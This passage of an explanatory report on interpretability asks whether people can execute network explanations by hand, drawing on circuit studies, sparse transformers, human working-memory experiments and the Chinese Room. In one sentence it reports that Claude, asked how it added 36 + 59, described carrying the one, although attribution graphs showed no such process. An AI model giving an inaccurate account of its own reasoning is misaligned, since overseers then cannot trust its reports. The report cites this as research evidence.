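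The choice between the two accounts matters when someone alters the network. Reduced to a single circle, the Pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. Someone who executed the Clock procedure with one frequency, believing it described the Pizza network, would not have predicted this pattern of failures. The network's other circles normally compensate for them, and with three circles it reached 91 per cent. The Clock network with three circles still got every sum right. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others that don't arrange the numbers in a circle at all.

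### When two accounts both pass

A measurement inside the network settled the question for the Clock and the Pizza, but that isn't guaranteed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. A person could also check for "only the first" and "only the second", and answer 1 if either holds. The two procedures agree on all four possible inputs but have different intermediate results.

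The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough to try every possibility. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate results. They tested each group with interchange interventions, the method behind InterpBench, to see whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. Starting from the network instead, the researchers found many subsets that compute XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of each subset.

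This result limits what hand execution can establish, even in combination with a check of the internal steps. The result depends heavily on the freedom to choose the translation, as in the invented network that compared shares of the text but could pass for one that crosses out names. XOR is also an extreme case, since it has only four inputs on which two explanations could differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers can either accept several explanations, so long as each one predicts the network's behavior or helps to control it, or demand stricter criteria. The first option is enough for someone who wants only to predict outputs, but not for someone who claims that "the network works this way."

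Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several standard methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Hand execution gives some protection because a person can't calculate anything from a persuasive label for part of a random network, and if a procedure does yield answers, they can check them against the network's. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as Zhong and colleagues did with their two formulas.

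### Repeated names in GPT-2 small

The procedure for Mary and John, which a person can carry out in minutes, comes from the best-known circuit in a language model. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head adds numbers to the residual stream rather than crossing out a name, and the model's preference for one name is a difference between two logits.

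Several of the classes correspond loosely to the three steps. Some heads detect the repetition, others use this to turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. But one class of heads lowers the right answer's score, and another takes over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers. The three steps include neither class. If a person imitates the ablation by deleting step 3, the procedure gives no answer, whereas the ablation damages the model much less.

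A person cannot practically execute the circuit itself instead of the summary. Each head has 196,608 weights, so 26 heads have about 5.1 million. At ten seconds per weight, multiplying through them for a single token would take more than a year and a half.

The summary is also more accurate at the task than the model is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on such sentences at 79.7 per cent. The three steps always produce the right name, so they disagree with the model about one time in five. Agreement could be higher if only the scores of the two names were compared, because the model could not then answer with another word. Either way, the procedure can't predict the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit reproduces the behaviour, includes everything the model uses for it, and contains only heads that are needed,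 and they conclude that gaps remain.

The three-step procedure also isn't specific to this circuit, and would work equally well for the one in the Pythia family of language models. Sun and Toneva note earlier findings that Pythia models solve the same task with a different circuit, which stays the same across models of all sizes. Their measure of shared interpretation averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

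### Curve detectors

In an older case from image recognition, researchers went further in one respect by rebuilding the mechanism from their own description. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how earlier layers produce these responses. Small edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. A connection is positive where the orientations fit together along a curve and negative where they conflict. The same pattern repeats, rotated, for each orientation.

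The researchers then wrote replacement weights by hand from these rules, without copying the trained values, and the resulting curve detectors worked. This is strong evidence that the description leaves out nothing essential about curve detection. A person could in principle use the hand-written weights to calculate how strongly a given image patch excites a given detector.

With this arithmetic, a person can work out where a curve is and which way it bends, but not the network's output, which is a label such as "teapot". To get from the curve to the label, they would need similar rules for the later layers, where researchers at the time found almost no readable neurons. Cammarata now blames the design of InceptionV1. He reports that in retrained versions with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, but writing a neuron's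 weights by hand is still much harder than interpreting it.

### How language models add

Large language models also learn to add numbers without being trained specifically to do so. Two accounts of how they do it appeared within a few months of each other.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No neuron computes the sum, and the heuristics apply in no set order. The model gives the right answer because that answer gets the highest total score. The adding network of Nanda and colleagues works similarly, since each of its frequencies raises the scores of many candidate answers and only the right one scores highly on all of them.

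*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) presents attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a second, more readable model trained to imitate the MLPs of the model being studied. For 36 + 59, the graph for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out the last digit as if from a table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

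A person can apply this to other sums to some extent. For 47 + 25, the last digit is 2. If the rough estimate is between 67 and 77, the nearest number ending in 2 is 72, the correct answer. If the estimate is 66, the answer comes out as 62. To predict the model's answers to new sums, especially its errors, a person needs to know how it arrives at the estimate, and the graph for 36 + 59 isn't enough to determine that. For the bag of heuristics, knowing what kinds of heuristic exist is not enough to compute anything. With the full list of neurons, their patterns and the amounts they add, a person could total the contributions, but that list is much closer to the network's weights than to a method.

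The two accounts agree that these models do not add column by column and carry, as children learn to. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. That explanation is complete, easy to execute and always gives the right answer, but the graph shows no such process. This is a clear example of a procedure that passes the hand-execution test on outputs but gets the steps wrong.

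Attribution graphs also do not fully explain why an attention head attends where it does, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The connections between features are too noisy to read for prompts in general, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. A person with a new prompt and no access to the model therefore has no graph to follow.

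### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models that should be easier to read from the start. During training they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has just a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers.

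For each task, Gao and colleagues mean-ablated as much of the model as they could, taking the means over ordinary text, while keeping its task performance above a fixed standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. They then picked three circuits that looked simple and spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each.

| Task | Published circuit | All connections of its main components |
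|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right kind of quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

A node here is a single neuron or a single channel that carries one number, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

A person can follow the quotation-mark circuit using the real weights as well as in words. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. If the value is positive, the model closes with a double mark. Gao and colleagues print all nine weights, so a person could do the arithmetic for the relevant tokens in a few minutes. Of the circuits in trained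 language models discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting the standard using the network's actual numbers.

The bracket circuit is more interesting because it makes mistakes that the explanation predicts. The model should write two closing brackets if a list is nested. One channel marks every opening bracket. An attention head averages this mark over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. The model therefore uses the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets, not the number of brackets still open.

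Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with two opening brackets among eight tokens has an average of 0.25, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list is 20 tokens long, the average drops to 0.1 and the model writes only one. If a comment before a flat list contains stray brackets, so that there are three opening brackets in 12 tokens, the average is again 0.25 and the model writes two closing brackets when the list needs only one.

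Gao and colleagues found that both tricks worked on the full model, before any deletions, and that the first also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. A reader told only that the circuit "counts nesting depth" would have expected correct answers in all these cases, but a person who executes the averaging step gets the same wrong answers as the model, for the same reason.

The researchers nevertheless simplified the published version. They merged some parts that seemed redundant and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. They don't give a number for the threshold in the text, but anyone can recover it from the weights they released. They are "confident" of the quotation-mark mechanism and "reasonably confident" of this one, and say full confidence would require a stricter test such as causal scrubbing.

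Gao and colleagues call the circuit for variables only partially interpretable, but from inspecting it they believe it works in two steps. If the code contains `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token. When the name appears again, a second head finds a token carrying that name and retrieves the information there. A person can do the same by looking up where the variable was first assigned, then writing `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

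Three circuits out of 20 tasks, chosen for their simplicity, are little evidence about the rest of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled weights at random to cover more of it. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where in a text the removal mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. For example, a rule might be that a weight matters near verbs like "shouted". Such rules describe when a weight has an effect but not what the effect is, so even a complete set of them would not form a procedure.

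Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable ones. As a first step toward linking the two kinds, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" value and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

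### Neurons as readable units

Other recent work looks for readable parts in ordinary models as they are. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what one counts as a single job.

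*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), gives the underlying arithmetic, in which a neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation.

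A person can do that arithmetic on paper, but estimating the activation from a description in words is harder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this using a language model as the judge in place of a person. Given only a description of a neuron, the judge could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They also removed neurons and substituted activations that the judge had estimated token by token. Where the neurons were strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible substitution of this kind could repair. A description is therefore enough to estimate a neuron's activation fairly well, though not exactly.

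The number of neurons in a circuit can be small for narrow behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Given a description of each neuron and a rule for combining them, a person spending ten seconds on each could go through them all in about 17 minutes.

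The numbers are far larger for general text. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's expert neurons (those in blocks that the model uses selectively) raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai then asked how many neurons other models must keep to hold the rise in loss within the same limit. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron took only one ten-second step, a person would need 39 hours to work through one token in the smallest model and 33 days in the largest.

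testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection to the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues. People want to interpret these models partly in order to foresee what they will do in situations nobody has tried, so it matters which texts the descriptions come from. The bracket circuit passed a small test of that kind, because its explanation included the step that goes wrong on long lists. A neuron's description summarises the passages on which researchers have seen it fire, and it may be silent about the ones they haven't.

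## How much people can execute: working memory, errors and time

The times given so far for the procedures assume that a person takes ten seconds per step, never loses their place and makes no mistakes. In experiments on this kind of work, people do worse than this.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the short-term store in which a person holds and manipulates a few items at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan estimated that it holds about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as a unit because the group means something to them. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, twelve digits that form four chunks for someone who recognises each group, such as 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond's number.

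The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Cowan's figure applies when an experiment gives people little chance to group items or draw on long-term memory, as *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* points out. Capacity also depends on the material. People can repeat about eight digits or six concrete words, but they retain only four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the rival account, in which people can store any number of items but each addition makes the others less precise. The dispute makes little difference to hand execution, since on either account a person can rely on only a handful of intermediate results at a time.

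### Tracing a program without paper

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how these limits affect people working through a computer program. They recruited people online who could read simple Python programs and told them not to use pen and paper.

In one experiment, 15 people saw ten variables with their values, such as x = 4, for two seconds each. They then tried to recall the value of every variable, in a random order. On average they got 6.5 right when the names were letters and 7.2 when the names were nouns, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores varied widely, and five people averaged nine or better with both kinds of name.

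Another experiment added arithmetic. The programs had 11 lines and began like this:

```
x = 3 + 4
t = x - 1
b = t + x
z = x - b
```

Each line disappeared once the person had entered its value, and the run ended at the first wrong answer, on average near line eight. The 14 people in the analysis made 101 errors. Crichton and colleagues classed 53 of them as substitutions, in which the person seems to have used the wrong variable's value. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t instead of b. The other 48 were calculation errors, which came earlier, at a median of line 3.5 compared with line 7 for substitutions.

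The share of substitutions may be somewhat too high. Crichton and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a substitution whenever swapping variables could have produced it, and with more variables, more wrong answers will match a swap by coincidence. Both kinds of error were still common. Over the 140 runs, which covered roughly 1,070 lines, people made an error about every 11 lines and a calculation error about every 22, although they only had to add and subtract small numbers.

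People also didn't always follow the order of the program. In a further experiment they could return to any line, but a line came into focus only when they pointed at it. In 45 per cent of runs they started at the top, as a computer would. In the rest they started at the bottom and looked up each value when they needed it. The second method led to 1.37 extra visits per line, apparently because people forgot what they had been looking for. Both methods give the right answer if carried out correctly, but someone who works backwards doesn't follow the steps in the order that the network does, according to the explanation.

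### What paper changes

Writing values on paper removes most of the storage limit, because a person can look them up again. Crichton and colleagues say that many of their experiments would have come out very differently if they had allowed paper. Arithmetic, time and the risk of losing one's place still limit what a person can execute. Using paper also makes it possible to read an out-of-date value by mistake.

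A short program from Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, shows how that can happen. It starts with a = 10, b = 3 and t = 0, and then goes through the following three lines three times, with i equal to 1, 2 and 3:

```
t = a
a = i + b
b = t - i
```

| Round | t | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| i = 1 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
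| i = 2 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| i = 3 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

The program ends with a = 5 and b = 8. Its three variables are few enough to hold in memory, but each changes three times, and every new value depends on others that have just changed or are about to change.

Cunningham and colleagues gave this and other problems to students on an introductory programming course and collected their scratch paper. On this problem, students who wrote out every value in one of the two most common layouts were right 82 or 92 per cent of the time, depending on the layout. Of the eight who wrote no trace, three were right. Students who wrote an incomplete trace did worst, with one right answer out of 11. Across all the code-reading problems, students were right 82 per cent of the time when they wrote a trace and 61 per cent when they left the page blank. The comparison can't show that writing caused the difference,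 since students who understand loops are probably also better at writing complete traces.

Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018) ran a randomised test of the same idea in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*. They spent five to ten minutes teaching 13 beginners to execute a program strictly line by line and to keep its variables in a table, crossing out each old value as they wrote the new one. Another 11 beginners used whatever methods they already had. The trained group averaged 30 points out of 36 on six problems, against 24.6 for the other group, and its scores varied much less. The groups were small and the result only just reached statistical significance. The largest gain was on a problem with several variables and nested conditions, where keeping track is hardest. The trained group still lost a sixth of the points, even though the programs were a few dozen lines at most.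 Some of its errors probably came from misunderstanding the programming language, a problem that an explanation in plain instructions would avoid.

### How errors add up

If a person gets each step wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils the answer, the chance of getting through $n$ steps correctly is $(1-p)^n$. Even a small $p$ makes an error likely if the procedure is long enough. The table gives this chance at two error rates, for procedures from the report's earlier examples and for two round numbers of steps.

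| Procedure | Steps | 1% errors per step | 0.1% errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated (Mary and John) | 23 | 79% | 98% |
| Fraction of x's in a four-token input | 34 | 71% | 97% |
| | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| Most frequent letter among 150 | 175 | 17% | 84% |
| | 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| Addition modulo 113 with five cosines per candidate | 1,694 | 0.000004% | 18% |

One error in a hundred steps is much better than Crichton's participants did at mental arithmetic. The formula is too pessimistic in treating every slip as a wrong answer, since someone who miscounts the b's in a long string by one will usually still pick the right letter. But it also ignores fatigue, which makes errors more likely.

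The definition of a hand-executable explanation refers to the answer a person reaches by following it correctly, so these slips don't count against the explanation, but they make it harder to test. Suppose an explanation takes 50 steps and, when followed correctly, should agree with a network on 95 per cent of inputs. At one error per hundred steps, 39 per cent of runs contain a mistake, and a disagreement with the network is more likely to come from the person's mistake than from a flaw in the explanation. The tester needs an error rate nearer one in a thousand, or some way of catching mistakes.

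People who calculated for a living caught errors by doing the work twice. From the 1760s, Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, organised the calculations for the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables that sailors used to find their position. Two people did each calculation separately, and a third, the comparer, looked for discrepancies. Two people working independently rarely make the same mistake. Maskelyne dismissed a pair who had copied from each other, since their agreement was no longer evidence that their results were correct. The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938, employed several hundred people, many of whom knew little mathematics. Its planners broke the calculations down into worksheets of single operations and built in repeated checks, and its tables became known for having very few errors.

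How much duplication helps depends on how often the workers compare results. Suppose two people each make one error per hundred steps on a calculation of 1,000 steps. If they compare only their final answers, they will almost never both be right. If they compare after every ten steps and redo any block on which they differ, both will get a block right on the first attempt 82 per cent of the time. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. The whole calculation then comes out right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent for one person without checks. This takes about 2,400 steps of work instead of 1,000, plus the comparisons. Duplication can therefore make long calculations reliable, but any limit on total steps must also cover the repeated work.

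### A thousand people run three models

Slack and colleagues ran the largest direct test of whether people can execute a model, and measured the work by the number of operations. Each of the 1,000 participants ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The models were trained on artificial data with two, three or five inputs, so participants couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge.

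Participants followed a diagram for the tree. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with instructions to multiply across, write down each product and then add down. The instructions also included how to calculate the last formula with a search engine. The study therefore tested whether people could follow written steps with their intermediate results in front of them, which is close to what hand execution requires.

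Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. After running each model, participants had to say what its output would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for new ones. Slack and colleagues analysed responses from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
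|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

On the changed input, the score for the neural network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which is evidence about whether people understood what they had just executed.

The scores on the original input also overstate how many people executed the models correctly, because people who made mistakes could still tick the right box by chance. If they all had an even chance of doing so, only about 54 per cent carried out the tree correctly, 27 per cent the logistic regression and 20 per cent the network. The network had only three neurons per hidden layer, and participants had a worksheet and a calculator available. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood what they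 were supposed to do on the worksheets, so better instructions might have helped.

The network took noticeably longer than the other models, in some cases over 30 minutes. The worksheet that Slack and colleagues print for a network with two inputs has 40 lines to fill in, and one for five inputs would have 49. At ten seconds a line, 49 lines would take about eight minutes. The slowest participants needed more than half a minute per line, including the time to read the instructions, so estimates based on ten seconds a step are too low for people like them. The participants were also paid to finish, and Slack and colleagues say that someone without that incentive might give up.

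They suggest that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. This ceiling is tentative because all the models of that size were neural networks, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of model type. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only among the decision trees. The limit also counts computer operations rather than human actions. Each question in a tree counts as three operations, so 100 operations correspond to about 32 questions.

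Two other studies, which Slack and colleagues summarise, only partly fit this picture. In six experiments with 900 people, Lage and colleagues tested sets of if-then rules of varying complexity. People took longer with more complex rules, but their accuracy did not change significantly. They may have avoided extra mistakes by working more slowly, which is possible as long as they can see every rule and don't have to multiply decimals. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were better at simulating models whose inner calculations they could see than models that showed only their results. So showing the steps helps, and adding steps first makes people slower. Accuracy seems to suffer when the individual steps are hard or there are very many of them.

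### A model made for doing by hand

Doctors use models that somebody has cut down to suit these limits. An example is the CHADS₂ score, introduced in 2001 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The doctor adds up points:

- heart failure: 1
- high blood pressure: 1
- age 75 or over: 1
- diabetes: 1
- an earlier stroke or a brief warning stroke: 2

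An 80-year-old with diabetes and an earlier stroke scores 4. In the study that introduced the score, patients with 4 points who weren't taking blood thinners had about 8.5 strokes per 100 patients per year, compared with 1.9 for patients with no points.

Like a logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum, but its weights are 1 and 2, every input is a yes or a no, and a table replaces the final formula. A person answers five questions and does at most four additions, which takes less than two minutes and means remembering one running total. Slack's participants, by contrast, had to multiply numbers such as −218 by weights such as 0.2. The simpler calculation loses detail, since a patient of 74 and a patient of 40 get the same number of points for age. Many guidelines later moved to a longer version with more age bands and items.

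People who design a score can decide what to leave out, because the score is the model. Someone explaining a trained network has to check that rounding its weights to 1 and 2 doesn't change the network's answers. Some of the work on such worksheets is unnecessary, though. In Slack's logistic regression, participants were told to finish by putting the total through an exponential formula and answering "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have skipped the formula, which was the hardest line on the sheet.

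### The human window

The computer scientist Donald Michie viewed these limits in terms of a trade-off between storage and calculation. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) places problem-solving programs on a scale, from those that look everything up in a huge table and hardly calculate to those that store little and search through enormous numbers of possibilities. The human window is the narrow band in between, where a program's storage and calculation are both on a human scale.

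Their example of a program outside the window is a chess table that Kenneth Thompson presented in 1977. It listed the best move in each of about four million endgame positions with a king and queen against a king and rook. With best play the queen's side nearly always wins. Thompson had the table play the rook's side and invited two International Masters to beat it. They failed repeatedly, although every position they faced could be won. The table kept moving its rook away from its king, which chess players learn never to do. When the masters asked for the strategy, Thompson could only say that the move was in the table.

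Anyone could have carried out the table's instructions, and if the entries were in order, finding one would take about 22 comparisons. But at 50 entries to a page, the table would fill 80,000 pages. A searching program can print every line of play it considered, but Michie and Johnston point out that there might be a million or more, too many for anyone to take in. They were less concerned with execution than with people who have to supervise a machine and need to know why it did something. They wanted programmers to give up some performance to make programs that people could follow.

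### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) made the idea of a cognitive window testable. Their window has two bounds, one on learning a rule and one on using it.

The bound on learning concerns how many possible rules a learner has to choose among. With $m$ templates for a clause, $p$ basic concepts and at most $j$ conditions per clause, the number of possible rules with $n$ clauses is

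$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

Ai and colleagues used four templates, two concepts and two conditions in their main experiment, so each further clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are 1,024 rules of two clauses, about a million of four and about 34 billion of seven. They conjecture that an explanation does harm if the number of possible rules is too large for the people learning from it.

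The bound on use compares the effort of applying the rule with the effort of solving the problem from the basic concepts alone. Effort is estimated by adding up the symbols in everything a person has to keep track of. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single legal move comes to 34. A rule that isn't clearly easier to apply than the direct solution is not expected to help.

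To test this, the researchers needed a game that people didn't already know, because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. They disguised noughts and crosses as a contest for nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all of one island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers translated these into text and pictures. The two-move rule is to choose a move that leaves you with two separate threats to win and your opponent with none. The three-move rule is to choose a move that makes exactly one threat and that, once your opponent has blocked it, leaves you in a position where the two-move rule works.

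The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online whose performance before training was neither very good nor very bad. All practised with the correct answers, but only half also saw the explanations. After training, those who had seen the explanations did better than the others on positions that could be won in two moves, but worse on three-move wins. The explanations made no difference on one-move wins, as Ai and colleagues expected, since spotting an immediate win is already as easy as applying the rule.

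The finding is a reason not to assume that a correct rule can only help, but it supports the window less strongly than it first appears to. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people could learn from the strategies that participants described in the same experiment. The estimates were two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students. They then noted that the harmful rule, which had seven clauses, was over the limit. One harmful rule above a limit estimated afterwards doesn't establish where the limit is. The smaller trial with students showed no significant effect.

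The experiment also tested memory for the rule, because participants saw the explanations during training and then had to play without them, as in the test for theory simulatability. Half-remembering a three-stage rule may well be worse than having no rule. Participants with the three-move rule on a card beside the board might have done better than either group, but Ai and colleagues did not try this.

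### What expertise, notation and named parts can change

People often object first that working memory is too limited for anyone to follow an explanation of a large network. If a person can hold only four things in mind, an account with hundreds of parts seems impossible to follow. The usual reply is that people can group the parts into chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) points out that chunks can contain other chunks, as paragraphs consist of phrases, phrases of words and words of letters. Four chunks of four chunks of four items make 64 items. Filan's proposal to describe a network as nested pseudocode has the same structure.

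Chunking works only if the person already knows the chunks, so "911" helps only people who have met it before. Chunking also helps less when order matters. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people had learned some words in pairs. When they could recall the words in any order, they did as well with six pairs as with six single words, so pairing doubled the number of words they recalled. When they had to recall the words in the exact order, they did only as well with four pairs as with eight single words, so pairing didn't help. Steps in a procedure usually have to come in the right order, so a person following a long procedure is safer with the text at hand.

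Naming part of a procedure can make the procedure easier to learn. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught 79 people to sort fruit by weight using a balance that compared two at a time. One way to sort is to merge short sorted rows into longer ones. Once "merge" has a name, a program can define sorting in three rules instead of five. People who learned merging before sorting sorted significantly better than people who learned it after, although everyone received the same lessons. Written explanations of merging did not significantly change the scores.

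Naming a procedure doesn't reduce the work of carrying it out. Sorting ten fruits by weight, comparing two at a time, takes at least 22 weighings in the worst case. The single instruction "sort the list" is easier to remember than a full description of the steps, and it's harder to get lost in, but the person still has to make just as many comparisons and has just as many chances to get one wrong.

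Notation can reduce both work and errors. Crossing out old values prevents people from using them by mistake, and the whole-number points of a medical score replace decimal multiplication. Practice makes each step quicker and more reliable, and an expert may do in one step what a beginner does in five. Finding a different method reduces the work most. According to Michie and Johnston, people who perform astonishing feats of mental arithmetic are good at quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic trivial, rather than especially good at calculating.

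Someone explaining a network can't replace its algorithm with an easier one. A prodigy could add two numbers modulo 113 within seconds, but not by the algorithm used by the network trained on that task. Carrying out the network's algorithm by hand means calculating all 565 cosines. A better cosine table would speed up each calculation, and a second person could catch errors.

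## Whether carrying out a procedure is enough for understanding

With a cosine table and a good worksheet, someone could carry out all 3,439 steps of the network's method for adding modulo 113, hand in the right answer and never find out that the task was addition. Two premises turn cases like this into an argument that execution isn't enough for understanding:

1. A person can carry out a procedure correctly without knowing what its symbols stand for or what it is for.
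2. A person who doesn't know these things doesn't understand how the procedure produces the behaviour.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because an effective procedure must not require insight from the person carrying it out. This makes hand execution an awkward standard. Gaps in an explanation are easiest to see when the person following it adds nothing of their own, but such a person may also learn nothing from the work. The second premise is more open to dispute.

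### The room and the stadium

In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person follows to produce moves. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this person needn't know how to play chess, or even that "N–QB7" is a chess move.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the case in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He was responding to claims about a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could infer the unstated fact that he didn't eat it, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

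Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a Chinese story, Chinese questions about it and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape and specify which ones to hand back. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers match those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of the story, and he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, whether a person or a computer runs it.

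According to the "systems reply", the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and scratch paper does. Searle answers that a person who memorised the rules and worked outdoors would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the case against hand execution doesn't depend on who is right, because interpretability researchers want a person to understand the network, not just a system that includes the person.

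Searle's answer also counts against theory simulatability. Someone who has memorised the rules can carry them out on a blank sheet of paper, so passing this stricter test doesn't guarantee understanding either. But it is hard to imagine anyone memorising so many meaningless rules. Someone who can reproduce a long procedure from memory has probably made some sense of it by grouping it into meaningful chunks.

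A Soviet physicist writing as A. Dneprov had already made a similar argument using a crowd. In *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) imagines 1,400 young mathematicians sitting in rows in a Moscow stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day the organiser, Professor Zarubin, reveals that they acted as the parts of a computer and together translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. One delegate objects that a single neuron doesn't think either, since many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of thoughts that no participant was aware of.

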